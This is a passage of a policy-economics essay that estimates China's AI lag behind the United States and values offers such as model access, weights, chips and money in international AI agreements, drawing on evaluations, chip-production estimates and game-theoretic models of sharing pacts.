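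Developers can train towards published tests, on purpose or by accident, more easily than towards tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can make open-weight models look worse than they are, because testers often rent the models from outside companies that may run them badly. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on its own rented chips and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also chose its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate of eight months is probably the best single figure for that model, though it comes from a government that is competing with China.

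A rival's lag depends on the type of task, even within one field. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best American models from February. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model from the previous November. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long task. But if the buyer wants a system that works unsupervised for long stretches, the longer lag is the relevant one.

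AISI also warns against assuming that open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The first test of this came in July, when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never took control of the target program, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

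The estimate also depends on how scores are converted to months. Epoch AI measures China's lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score and counting the time since the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Suppose a Chinese model drew level with the American leader on a Monday, and an American company released a model 7 points better on Tuesday. By Epoch's method, China would be one day behind. But Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 7 points is six months of progress.

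This may be why Epoch's lags for open-weight models look short compared with its gaps. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap of early 2026 is nearly seven months of progress, but the average lag was four months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to measure a lag when progress comes in jumps. An analyst can count from the leader's nearest model above the rival's score, count from the nearest one below, or draw smooth trend lines through both sides' results and measure the distance between them. The blogger prefers the trend lines. They also suit anyone valuing an offer, since the rival has to cover the whole 7 points regardless of when the leader released its model.

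An average also leaves out how the lag changes over time. Between releases the lag grows by a day every day, and one strong release can then cut it by months. Epoch's range for China runs up to 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. When Epoch's data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was then closer to eight months than to the average of seven.

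Some reports give the gap between models as a percentage instead of a length of time. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A percentage like that depends on where the scale starts. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index, so a model 8 points better is about 5% ahead. If Epoch had numbered its scale 100 points lower, the same model would be 16% ahead, but its lead in months would be the same. So a small percentage is no evidence that the rival is about to catch up.

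Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, builds on these numbers, assuming a seven-month American lead, and says that what countries want from such an agreement may be sensitive to the size of the gap. On the evidence above, six to eight months is a fair estimate of China's lag in 2026, and the low-end estimate is three or four months. At the illustrative $100bn a year, six to eight months is worth $49bn to $66bn.

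### What distillation and chip controls do to the lag

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months" and argued that if the United States and its allies acted quickly, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic again has a stake in the question, because the policies it wants would hold back its competitors.

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by getting American chips despite the controls, through smuggling or renting computers abroad, and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote use of them, and Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic thinks China is weak on the legal routes to chips, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce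 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% in 2027.

In Gan's terms, chip controls mostly reduce a, the rival's own research, and measures against distillation reduce d, diffusion. Gan estimates how each would change the 12 months the rival needs to catch a halted leader. Cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter raises the time to 13.5 months, halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9.

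The effect on the lag behind a leader that keeps moving is more lopsided, with diffusion mattering much more than the follower's own research. The gap settles at (v − a)/d, and dividing it by the leader's speed v gives the lag. With the worked example's numbers, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen the lag from 6 months to only 6.4. Stopping that research altogether would lengthen it to only 7.5 months, because the follower would go on copying. Halving diffusion would double the lag to 12 months, and cutting diffusion to a quarter would take the lag to 24. The lag would grow slowly, reaching about 11 months two years after diffusion halved.

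If Gan's diffusion share is right, Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would require the United States to cut off at least half of what China learns from American work. China learns through published research, people who change jobs and open-weight models as well as through distillation, and Anthropic's proposals do little about those other channels. The conclusion weakens if diffusion matters less than Gan assumes. With a diffusion share of 40%, cutting the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen the lag to more than eight months. The conclusion also weakens if copying needs a lot of compute, because chip controls would then reduce both a and d. Anthropic says that a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

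Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, examines other things that might speed up China's own research. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which Aschenbrenner counted in its favour, but Qian argues that electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. She also doesn't expect large numbers of Chinese researchers to return from abroad. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. If she is right, chips are the main thing that would change a over the next few years, so an analyst updating T would watch chip supply first.

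### How long imitation took in other industries

The AI figures cover only a few years, so it helps to know how long imitators have needed in other industries. The standard study is *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. It compared the time and money that firms spent developing 48 new chemical, drug, electronics and machinery products with what another firm spent, or would have had to spend, to bring out an imitation.

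On average, imitating took about 70% as long as inventing and cost about 65% as much, though in about half the cases the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the inventor's or above 90%. Even among successful patented products, competitors copied about 60% within four years.

If a leading AI model took 18 months from the first research to release, the average ratio would give an imitator starting from nothing a little over a year. Chinese laboratories are not starting from nothing, so their time should be shorter, and the measured lags of six to eight months are consistent with this. The comparison is loose because rivals' governments did not restrict sales of the main input to chemical companies and drug makers, and those companies could not query a competitor's product thousands of times a day to learn how it behaved.

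A rival short of computers also has to build somewhere to put them. Finke says the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt centre, which would use roughly the output of a large power station, is 12 months. A country that had the chips but no building for them would need at least that long before it could start training, however much its engineers knew. This delay matters more for a Gulf state than for China, which already has large data centres.

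### The rival's own estimate

The rival will base its decision on its own estimate of T, which draws on different information. The Chinese government may know about unreleased Chinese models and smuggled chips that American analysts can only guess at. It knows less about what American laboratories have not yet released.

Estimates for V4 Pro show how far apart the two sides could be. If Beijing believed DeepSeek's figures, it would think China was two months behind and would value access at $17bn. If Washington believed CAISI's, it would think China was eight months behind and would value it at $66bn. An American demand that cost China $40bn would then seem reasonable to Washington and absurd to Beijing, even if both were sincere.

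The rival also has a reason to understate T, because seeming close to catching up strengthens its bargaining position. Anthropic says that Chinese claims that export controls are futile come mainly from officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence American policy. It says executives at Chinese laboratories, by contrast, worry that a shortage of compute will leave them further behind. But executives who are asking their government for chips also have a motive to sound worried.

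American estimates of China's catch-up time may be too short for a different reason. Qian argues that people in Washington feel China is closer than tests show because they treat Chinese plans, electricity and factories as if they were capable models. When she asked them how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. A negotiator who thought China was closer than it is would assume American access saved China two or three months when it saved seven or eight, and would settle for a smaller concession than China might have been willing to make.

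## How access, model weights, chips and money differ as offers

China's AI models lag by six to eight months, but a leader can offer things other than models. A Chinese company would need years to match Nvidia's newest chip, and progress in AI would not entitle China to a share of American profits. Offers also differ in whether the leader can withdraw them after a quarrel and in how much of its lead it gives up by making them.

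The table compares the main offers, with the United States as leader and China as rival. Compute has two rows because buyers keep the chips and renters do not.

| Offer | What China would use instead | When China would have it | Can the leader take it back? | Effect on the leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered access to a model | Chinese models | 6 to 8 months | Yes, at any time | Shortens it if China learns from the model's outputs |
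| Weights or know-how | Chinese models and research | 6 to 8 months for today's level | No | Shortens it at once |
| Chips, sold | Chinese chips | 2 to 4 years for quality, after 2030 for quantity | Not once delivered | Shortens it over time |
| Compute, rented | Chinese chips | The same | Yes, at any time | Shortens it while the rental lasts |
| A share of AI income | Nothing | Never | Future payments only | Little, unless China can spend the money on AI |

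### Access to a model

With metered access, the rival's users send requests to a model on the leader's computers and pay by the amount of text it processes. The developer keeps the weights and, as Dennis and colleagues point out, can limit how far customers change the model's behaviour.

The delay formula fits offers of model access well. American access would lose most of its value once an equally good Chinese model arrived, because that model would do the same work. It might keep some value, because a customer of Claude also uses the chips that Claude runs on. If China had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted its model, some users would still pay for the American one. For heavy users, the catch-up time therefore depends partly on China's chip supply, which will take much longer to improve than its models.

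Access also lets the rival's developers distil the model. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and warned that the gap could reach nine months as American companies blocked distillation and Chinese ones lost rented chips. If this rough press estimate is about right, learning from American models and renting American chips together save Chinese laboratories three months or more, and an official access deal would restore some of that saving. The rival would then gain development time as well as the work the model does for it, and the leader would lose part of its lead.

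### Weights and know-how

A rival that receives a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, adapt it, and keep using it even if relations break down. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that copying the weights costs the leader almost nothing. But the leader immediately loses its whole advantage in that model.

Model weights have the same delay value as access, because the rival would otherwise wait just as long for a model of that level. But the rival must supply its own computers to run them. Goldstein and Salib argue that the best model in the world is of little use to a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival, since it could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies. For a country short of chips, weights may therefore be worth less than access in the first year, even though they are safer to depend on.

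They also explain why a bare promise to share each new model would not persuade a rival. The leader could build a better model in secret and share a worse one. China could compare the model it received with every published model, but not with one the United States had never released.

Know-how means the methods, code and data recipes behind a model. Companies guard these closely, and Dennis and colleagues note that knowing how to train a model is of little use to a developer that lacks the chips and data. For a country with good laboratories, know-how could be worth more than any single model, because it speeds up every later one. Sharing it would also mean giving up more, because the leader can stop sharing new methods but cannot take back the ones the rival has already learned. Some know-how spreads to the rival anyway, so part of what the leader offers may have a very short catch-up time.

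### Chips, and how far China trails

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The full report from Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, and that a Huawei chip has, on paper, about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million.

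The delay that an offer of chips removes depends on which chip the leader offers. Huawei's best chip this year does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, and the company plans to double performance in each of the next two generations. If it succeeds, its 2027 chip will roughly match the H100. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. A B200 sold to China at the end of 2026 would therefore save China about two years. Nvidia's new Rubin chip would save about four years if Huawei stays as far behind as Epoch AI expects. At the illustrative $100bn a year, those delays are worth $190bn and $363bn, compared with $49bn for half a year.

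Matching Nvidia's quantity would take longer. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. In 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China starts 18 times as much HBM production by the end of 2030, and Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, still fewer than Nvidia will make in 2026.

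Other estimates support this. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that Huawei's computing power will fall each year as a share of Nvidia's, even though the paper assumes that Huawei's production will grow from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced compute as the United States in 2026.

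SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic. It calculates that SMIC, the chipmaker Huawei relies on, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. But the processors also need memory, and according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, only a fifth of the HBM3 made by CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is usable. The same article reports that the bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That forecast is compatible with the others because Chinese companies' share also rises when foreign chips stop arriving.

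Chinese chips also have weaker software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips are at less of a disadvantage for running finished models, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2028 output at about 3% of Nvidia's when measured by memory speed, rather than 1%. Domestic chips are therefore a better substitute for buyers that mainly want to run models than for those that want to train them.

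### Why a chip gap of years leaves a model gap of months

China's models are only months behind America's, even if its chips are years behind. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report, describes a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. The study puts America's advantage in training compute at about 16 times and China's lag in models at about 6.5 months, and gives distillation as one of the main reasons the lag is so short.

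China also uses many foreign chips. The study puts its total compute at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips. According to the institute's figures, as reported by the Hindustan Times, rented foreign compute supplies nearly a quarter of China's total and smuggled chips another fifth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

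China's outside option is therefore Huawei's chips plus whatever it can smuggle or rent. An offer of chips is worth only what it adds to that supply, so if b is small, the offer may be worth less than the $363bn above even when the catch-up time is long. Tighter enforcement raises b by reducing that supply.

Selling chips also shortens the leader's lead, so the leader has less to offer in model access later. The Institute for Progress argues that American chips would add to China's compute without displacing Chinese ones, because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand even at peak production. As a rough guide, Gan's simple model implies that doubling China's compute would make its own research about 41% faster. China would then need about 10 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that had stopped advancing, and the value of access to the leader's models would fall from $98bn to $81bn.

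### Money, market access and security guarantees

Dennis and colleagues describe several ways to share AI income. Companies could commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, an idea called the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits and pass on the proceeds, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Recipients may prefer cash to goods of the same value because they can spend it on anything.

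The value of an offer of money doesn't depend on how long China would take to catch up. If China built a model as good as the best American one, it would earn money from that model whether or not it had accepted American payments, so refusing the payments would still mean giving them up. At a 5% discount rate, a payment of $10bn a year forever is worth $200bn, whether China is ten days or ten years behind.

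Money is also better suited to buying lasting concessions. Half a year of early access would compensate for a permanent concession costing at most $2.5bn a year, but a payment of $3bn a year would cover that cost every year. Money is more expensive for the leader to give, however, because copying a model costs almost nothing, while Americans would have to give up every dollar that China received. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and taxpayers would probably be even less willing to pay a rival.

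A fixed sum of money keeps its value as the rival catches up, but a percentage of American AI profits would lose part of its value, because those profits would shrink if Chinese companies took customers from American ones.

Market access, the right to sell goods in the leader's market, behaves much like money. Better AI might help Chinese factories make better cars, but it would not remove an American tariff on them. Security guarantees are a mixed case, because a rival with strong AI can defend itself better and so may need a promise of non-interference less, but the promise still covers things that its own strength cannot secure. Analysts therefore need to ask whether, and when, the rival would get each part of an offer anyway. The answers differ for model access, tariff cuts and a security promise, so valuing a package of all three by China's lag in models would badly undervalue the last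 two.

### Benefit sharing and power sharing

All the offers in the table are forms of benefit sharing. The rival gets some of what the leader's AI produces, and the leader still decides what to build and how to use it. Power sharing gives the rival a say in those decisions, such as a vote on which systems to train or a veto over military uses. The two overlap, since a country that receives a model's weights gains a good deal of power even without a vote.

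The distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power affects an offer's value because catching up gives a rival control only of its own AI. A Chinese laboratory that caught up with OpenAI would still have no say in what the Pentagon did with OpenAI's models. If Beijing's main worry is how Washington will use AI, a say in American decisions would keep much of its value after the gap closed. Power sharing may also be the only adequate return for the largest concessions, because a country that gives up its own advanced AI programme in exchange for benefits must trust the leader to keep providing them once the leader no longer has to.

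Under Goldstein and Salib's proposal for a joint laboratory, the United States and China would merge two of their best AI companies and put their public investment into the merged laboratory so that it stayed ahead of every other one. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the compute for running models roughly equally. Neither would have to trust the other to hand over its best model, because both would already have it.

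That holds only while the joint laboratory is the best. If either government secretly ran a better one, the problem of the inferior copy would return. The leader would also be deliberately giving up its lead. Goldstein and Salib think this is a good bargain because racing for dominance risks war and careless development, but an American official who sees the lead as the country's main protection would not. As China closes the gap, the United States has less of a lead to give up, so power sharing could become easier for it to accept even as its offers of model access lose value.

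Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that for countries without leading laboratories, "sharing" may resemble dependency and strengthen the two powers that already dominate AI. They write that many poorer countries want control over AI for their own development, not only the use of someone else's. The delay formula gives its highest values for countries that could never build the technology, but those countries may still turn down an offer that leaves them dependent.

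### The discount for cut-off risk

Every valuation so far assumes that the leader keeps supplying the benefit. Let q be the yearly chance that the leader stops, and suppose that the rival closed its own programme when it accepted the offer.

If the cut-off comes, the rival goes without the benefit b for the T years it needs to rebuild. Valued on the day of the cut-off, that loss equals the delay value V. The day could come at any time, and a loss that strikes at random with a yearly chance q counts today at q/(r + q) of its size. Subtracting it from the delay value leaves

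V − V × q/(r + q) = V × r/(r + q)

With a 5% discount rate (r) and a 10% yearly chance of cut-off (q), r/(r + q) is one-third, so an offer worth $190bn to a rival two years behind falls to $63bn. The reduction is this large because a rival without its own programme could be cut off in any future year, not only in the two years it would have spent catching up.

Rebuilding may also take longer than catching up would have, because the engineers will have found other work. If it takes five years, the loss on the day of the cut-off is $442bn. Two-thirds of that is $295bn, so accepting leaves the rival about $105bn worse off than refusing.

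A rival that keeps its programme running loses much less. It still reaches the capability after two years, so a cut-off after that costs it nothing and an earlier one costs only the rest of the wait. The value of the offer is then

b(1 − e^(−(r + q)T))/(r + q)

which is $173bn in the same example. The table gives the results for other levels of risk, with b at $100bn, r at 5% and a catch-up time of two years.

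| Yearly chance of cut-off | Programme closed, 2 years to rebuild | Programme closed, 5 years to rebuild | Programme kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $136bn | $64bn | $187bn |
| 5% | $95bn | −$31bn | $181bn |
| 10% | $63bn | −$105bn | $173bn |
| 20% | $38bn | −$164bn | $157bn |

At a 10% risk, a rival two years behind should refuse to close its programme if rebuilding would take more than about three years. For a rival half a year behind, the limit is nine months, because the offer is worth much less to it.

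The rival therefore has a strong reason to keep its laboratories open. Finishing the work would cost about $38bn, the figure given earlier, and would preserve $110bn of the offer's value even if rebuilding took only two years. The leader usually wants the rival to shut down its programme, but that would also remove the rival's insurance. A cap on training would remove some of that insurance, depending on how much the cap slows the rival's progress.

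The risk that the leader will cut off a benefit depends on what it offers. Once it has delivered weights or chips, it can withhold little except later versions and technical support, although Nvidia's new technology for tracking its chips' location may give the American government more control over them. The leader can still cut off metered access, rented compute and future payments. The offers that best suit a cautious rival are therefore mostly the ones that reduce the leader's lead the most. The main exception is money already paid.

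Rented compute, which Chinese companies used to get round the chip controls, is a recent example. American officials had advised that the export rules did not cover it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but the Commerce Department changed that position in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips installed long ago if the data centre later starts renting them to such a company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advised data centre owners to check whether existing arrangements would need a licence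 within a 90-day transition.

The effects appeared quickly. The Hindustan Times reported that Tencent's president said training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had delayed releases. Washington had tolerated this trade but never offered it in a deal, so it broke no promise. A Chinese planner would still consider the episode when judging the next American offer.

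Washington had loosened its rules on selling some advanced chips to China only that January. The newsletter AI Central argues that such reversals have taught Chinese planners that American access can change with politics. Given this record, 10% a year looks low for compute. At 30%, a rival that closed its programme would keep only a seventh of the delay value, even if it could rebuild as fast as it would have caught up.

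## How large a lead the offer needs

A leader that wants a particular concession can turn the delay formula round and ask how far ahead it must be before the rival would agree. Let s be the yearly cost of the concession as a share of the yearly benefit, so that giving up $10bn a year for access worth $100bn a year makes s 10%. The rival will accept a permanent concession only if s is less than 1 − e^(−rT), which means that its catch-up time has to be longer than

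T = −ln(1 − s)/r

With s at 10% and a discount rate of 5%, the leader needs to be more than 2.1 years ahead, because a rival that could build the capability itself in 2.1 years or less would gain nothing by signing.

### The shortest lead that works

The risk that the leader will withdraw the benefit makes the required lead much longer. The table gives the shortest workable lead for permanent concessions of different sizes, at a 5% discount rate.

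| Yearly cost of the concession (s) | No cut-off risk | 10% yearly cut-off risk, rival closes its programme | 10% yearly cut-off risk, rival keeps its programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the benefit | 1.0 years | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 7.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years | 18 years | 6.1 years |
| 30% | 7.1 years | 46 years | 15 years |
| 40% | 10 years | No lead is enough | No lead is enough |

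If the risk of being cut off is 10%, a rival that closes its own programme keeps only a third of the delay value. It should therefore refuse the offer if its loss from the concession is more than a third of the benefit, even if it could never build the capability itself.

These figures assume that the rival keeps bearing the loss from its concession after the leader cuts it off, as it would if it had dismantled factories or destroyed chips. If it could drop the concession on the day of the cut-off, both sides would be back where they started, and the cut-off risk would cancel out of the calculation. The lead needed for a 10% concession would then be 2.1 years again, provided that the rival could rebuild as fast as it would have caught up. If rebuilding took five years, the lead would have to be about four years. So a leader with an unreliable record can secure a training cap, which the rival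 can lift overnight, with a far shorter lead than it needs to secure the destruction of data centres.

The offer needs an even shorter lead if the concession is temporary. Leaving cut-off risk aside, a concession worth 10% of the benefit needs a lead of a little over five months if it lasts five years, and about ten months if it lasts ten. For an impatient rival with a discount rate of 20%, a lead of just over six months would be enough for a permanent 10% concession. China's measured lag of six to eight months is therefore enough for the five-year concession, but at a 5% discount rate it is enough for a permanent concession of only 2.5% to 3.3%.

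A lead long enough for the rival to sign can still be too short for the deal to hold. Gan models a pause in which each side could secretly resume training. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret breakout that nobody answers in time 3.2. With these values, a country won't cheat if it expects at least a 32% chance of being caught in time. Inspectors can reach that probability with little monitoring if they have a year, but they need a lot if they have three months, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the pact holds only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up with a halted leader.

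Gan's follower starts 12 months from catching up, but its stock of chips grows during the pause, so its catch-up time falls below the 6.9-month threshold after about 19 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would start at 4.4 months, so the agreement could not hold even at the beginning. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the threshold to about 3.4 months, and the agreement with the original follower could then last about 32 months. These thresholds depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and no evidence exists for how much a government would pay for control of AI. But they show that a lead of a few months leaves little time to catch a cheat, whatever the leader has offered.

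### Why the lead can also be too long

A longer lead makes the offer more valuable to the rival, but a leader so far ahead that it no longer fears the rival has little reason to offer benefits in exchange for the rival's restraint.

In a preliminary working paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model how large a lead the offer needs. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making nuclear weapons.

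In their model, two states build up a stock of AI discoveries, and one starts ahead. In every period, each state can do research at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with a fixed probability, and each discovery yields a benefit in every later period. The states split that benefit equally if both have the discovery, and the leader gets all of it if only the leader does.

Two states are racing to a discovery that amounts to "transformative AI", but nobody knows how many steps away it is. The first to reach it wins a prize in every later period, the other suffers a loss in every later period, and the race ends. Research also causes accidents at random, and each accident hurts both states equally, whoever caused it.

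Without an agreement, the states race to the end or until one falls so far behind that it gives up. The proposed pact is meant to hold without an outside enforcer. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the transformative discovery for itself. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

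The laggard benefits because its knowledge grows without the cost of research, and the leader benefits because it is certain to arrive first. Both also benefit because only one state causes accidents.

### The worked case

Stafford and Trager illustrate the pact with one set of numbers. Research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. A discovery yields 0.9 per period in total. A state doing research causes accidents that reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Both sides value each period at 95% of the one before.

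| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Would cooperate | Race |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would cooperate | Defects | Race |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries than share them.

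The leader cannot simply wait for the laggard to give up, because the laggard will keep researching however far behind it is. For a distant laggard, catching up by one discovery is worth half of 0.9 in every later period, or about 8.6 in present value. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.4, while the loss from trying, including accidents, is only 1.25.

The leader has less reason to keep the pact. If it withholds one discovery, it keeps the same 8.6 for itself, and the accidents the laggard would then cause by returning to research would lower the leader's payoff by about 2.7 over the rest of the race. Avoiding those accidents is not enough reason to share, so the leader must also fear losing the race, and at a gap of three it does not fear this enough.

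The gap is a number of discoveries, so its length in years depends on how long a period is. A state working alone would need five periods on average to make two discoveries, which is the workable gap. If the 95% corresponds to a discount rate of 5% a year, a period is a year and the workable gap is about five years. If the government discounts at 20% a year, a period is three months and the workable gap is about 15 months. At that higher rate, one discovery takes seven and a half months on average, so China's measured lag would put it about one discovery behind, where the laggard refuses. The model's numbers were not chosen to match the United States and China, so these conversions are only a guide to the units.

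### When a middling gap is needed and when any large gap will do

Stafford and Trager call the need for a middling gap the Goldilocks effect. They give four conditions that together are sufficient for it: discoveries come quickly enough, each one is unlikely to be the transformative one, ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, and the difference between winning and losing is large.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier. In the paper's example, cutting the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 makes the pact impossible at every gap. The laggard is then content to let the leader win, however close the two are, but the leader no longer minds the risk of losing and refuses to share anything.

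If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large enough gap prevents a race. This can happen because a distant laggard gives up. In the worked case, by the arithmetic above, it would do so if a discovery yielded less than about 0.33 per period instead of 0.9. It can also happen because accidents are so harmful that the leader goes on sharing, even with a laggard that has no hope of winning, to keep it from doing risky research. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

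AI systems already earn a lot of money, which suggests that the value of ordinary discoveries is not small. That would rule out the hopeful case in which the laggard gives up. It is harder to say whether the value is moderate or too high for any pact, because that depends on how governments weigh it against accidents that have not yet happened.

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) find a similar upper limit in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, which models two countries that may fight over what they produce. Better technology makes the poorer country more productive, which raises total output, but it also helps that country to arm. When the technological distance is large and conflict is likely, the leader loses more from the extra arms than it gains from the larger output, so it blocks the transfer.

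One test of the model used patents filed across borders between 1995 and 2018, with sanctions as a sign of conflict. Between countries in conflict, technology flowed from leaders to laggards less often when the gap between them was larger. Patent filings are a rough measure, since a country can learn a lot without anyone filing a patent there, and the pattern does not prove that governments were blocking transfers. But it suggests that a large gap makes sharing with an adversary rarer in practice as well as in models.

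A very long lead may also weaken the offer, because the leader has less to fear from breaking its word. Suppose each extra year of lead adds 2 percentage points to the annual chance of cut-off. A rival that closes its programme and cannot undo its concession would then never concede more than about 8% of the benefit's value. The most it would concede peaks at a lead of around nine years and falls after that. The 2-point figure is invented, but any such link between a long lead and unreliability limits how large a concession the leader can get by extending its lead.

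### Why sharing can hold where cash fails

Money does not lose value as the rival catches up, so on price alone it looked like the best way to buy a lasting concession. But Stafford and Trager find a weakness in the leader's incentive to keep paying.

If the leader pays the laggard to stop researching, each discovery the leader makes widens the gap. As the gap widens, the leader fears a race less and is willing to pay less. If there is a distance at which the laggard would drop out anyway, the leader will stop paying once it is that far ahead. The laggard can foresee this, so it will resume research shortly before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it will stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, until neither side has any reason to sign.

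A single large payment does not solve the problem, because the laggard could take the money and carry on researching.

Sharing discoveries avoids this by keeping the gap constant. The laggard's threat to resume racing is as serious after ten years as it was at the start, so the leader keeps sharing to avoid that race.

Cash works in some versions of the model, including some where sharing does not. If discoveries are rare, even a leader one step away from stopping would probably keep paying for a long time, so the laggard has no reason to leave early. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come fast and transformative AI is a long way off.

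In a footnote, Stafford and Trager put paid access in the same category as cash, because using a model through the developer's servers does not teach the customer how it works. This is a difficulty for most proposals to offer China American AI. If Chinese laboratories stopped work and relied on paid access, the gap would widen and Washington would have less and less reason to keep providing it. Sharing weights or methods would keep China in a position to resume. Distillation reduces this difference, because Chinese developers can also learn from paid access.

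### How well the model fits AI

The model leaves out diffusion, so its laggard learns from the leader only when the leader decides to share. Gan's follower, by contrast, gets most of its early progress through diffusion. Adding diffusion would make the pact less attractive to a close rival, which could pick up many of the older discoveries without it. Diffusion would also keep a distant rival in the race for longer, because a wider gap leaves more to copy. Both the smallest and the largest gap at which the pact works would probably rise.

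The two states in the model are also equally good at research, but China has much less compute than the United States, so its chance of a discovery in any given month is probably lower. That makes it a weaker threat at any given gap, so an American government would lose interest in sharing at a smaller gap.

Most important, the model assumes the laggard can restart its research instantly and at full strength. A real laboratory that stopped would lose engineers, and its chips would age. If the threat to resume faded, a sharing agreement would break down for the same reason as a cash one. As a partial answer, Stafford and Trager suggest that the laggard could still do related research as long as it stayed well short of the forbidden technology. China would still have working laboratories under a narrow ban on the largest training runs, but not under a ban on all advanced AI work.

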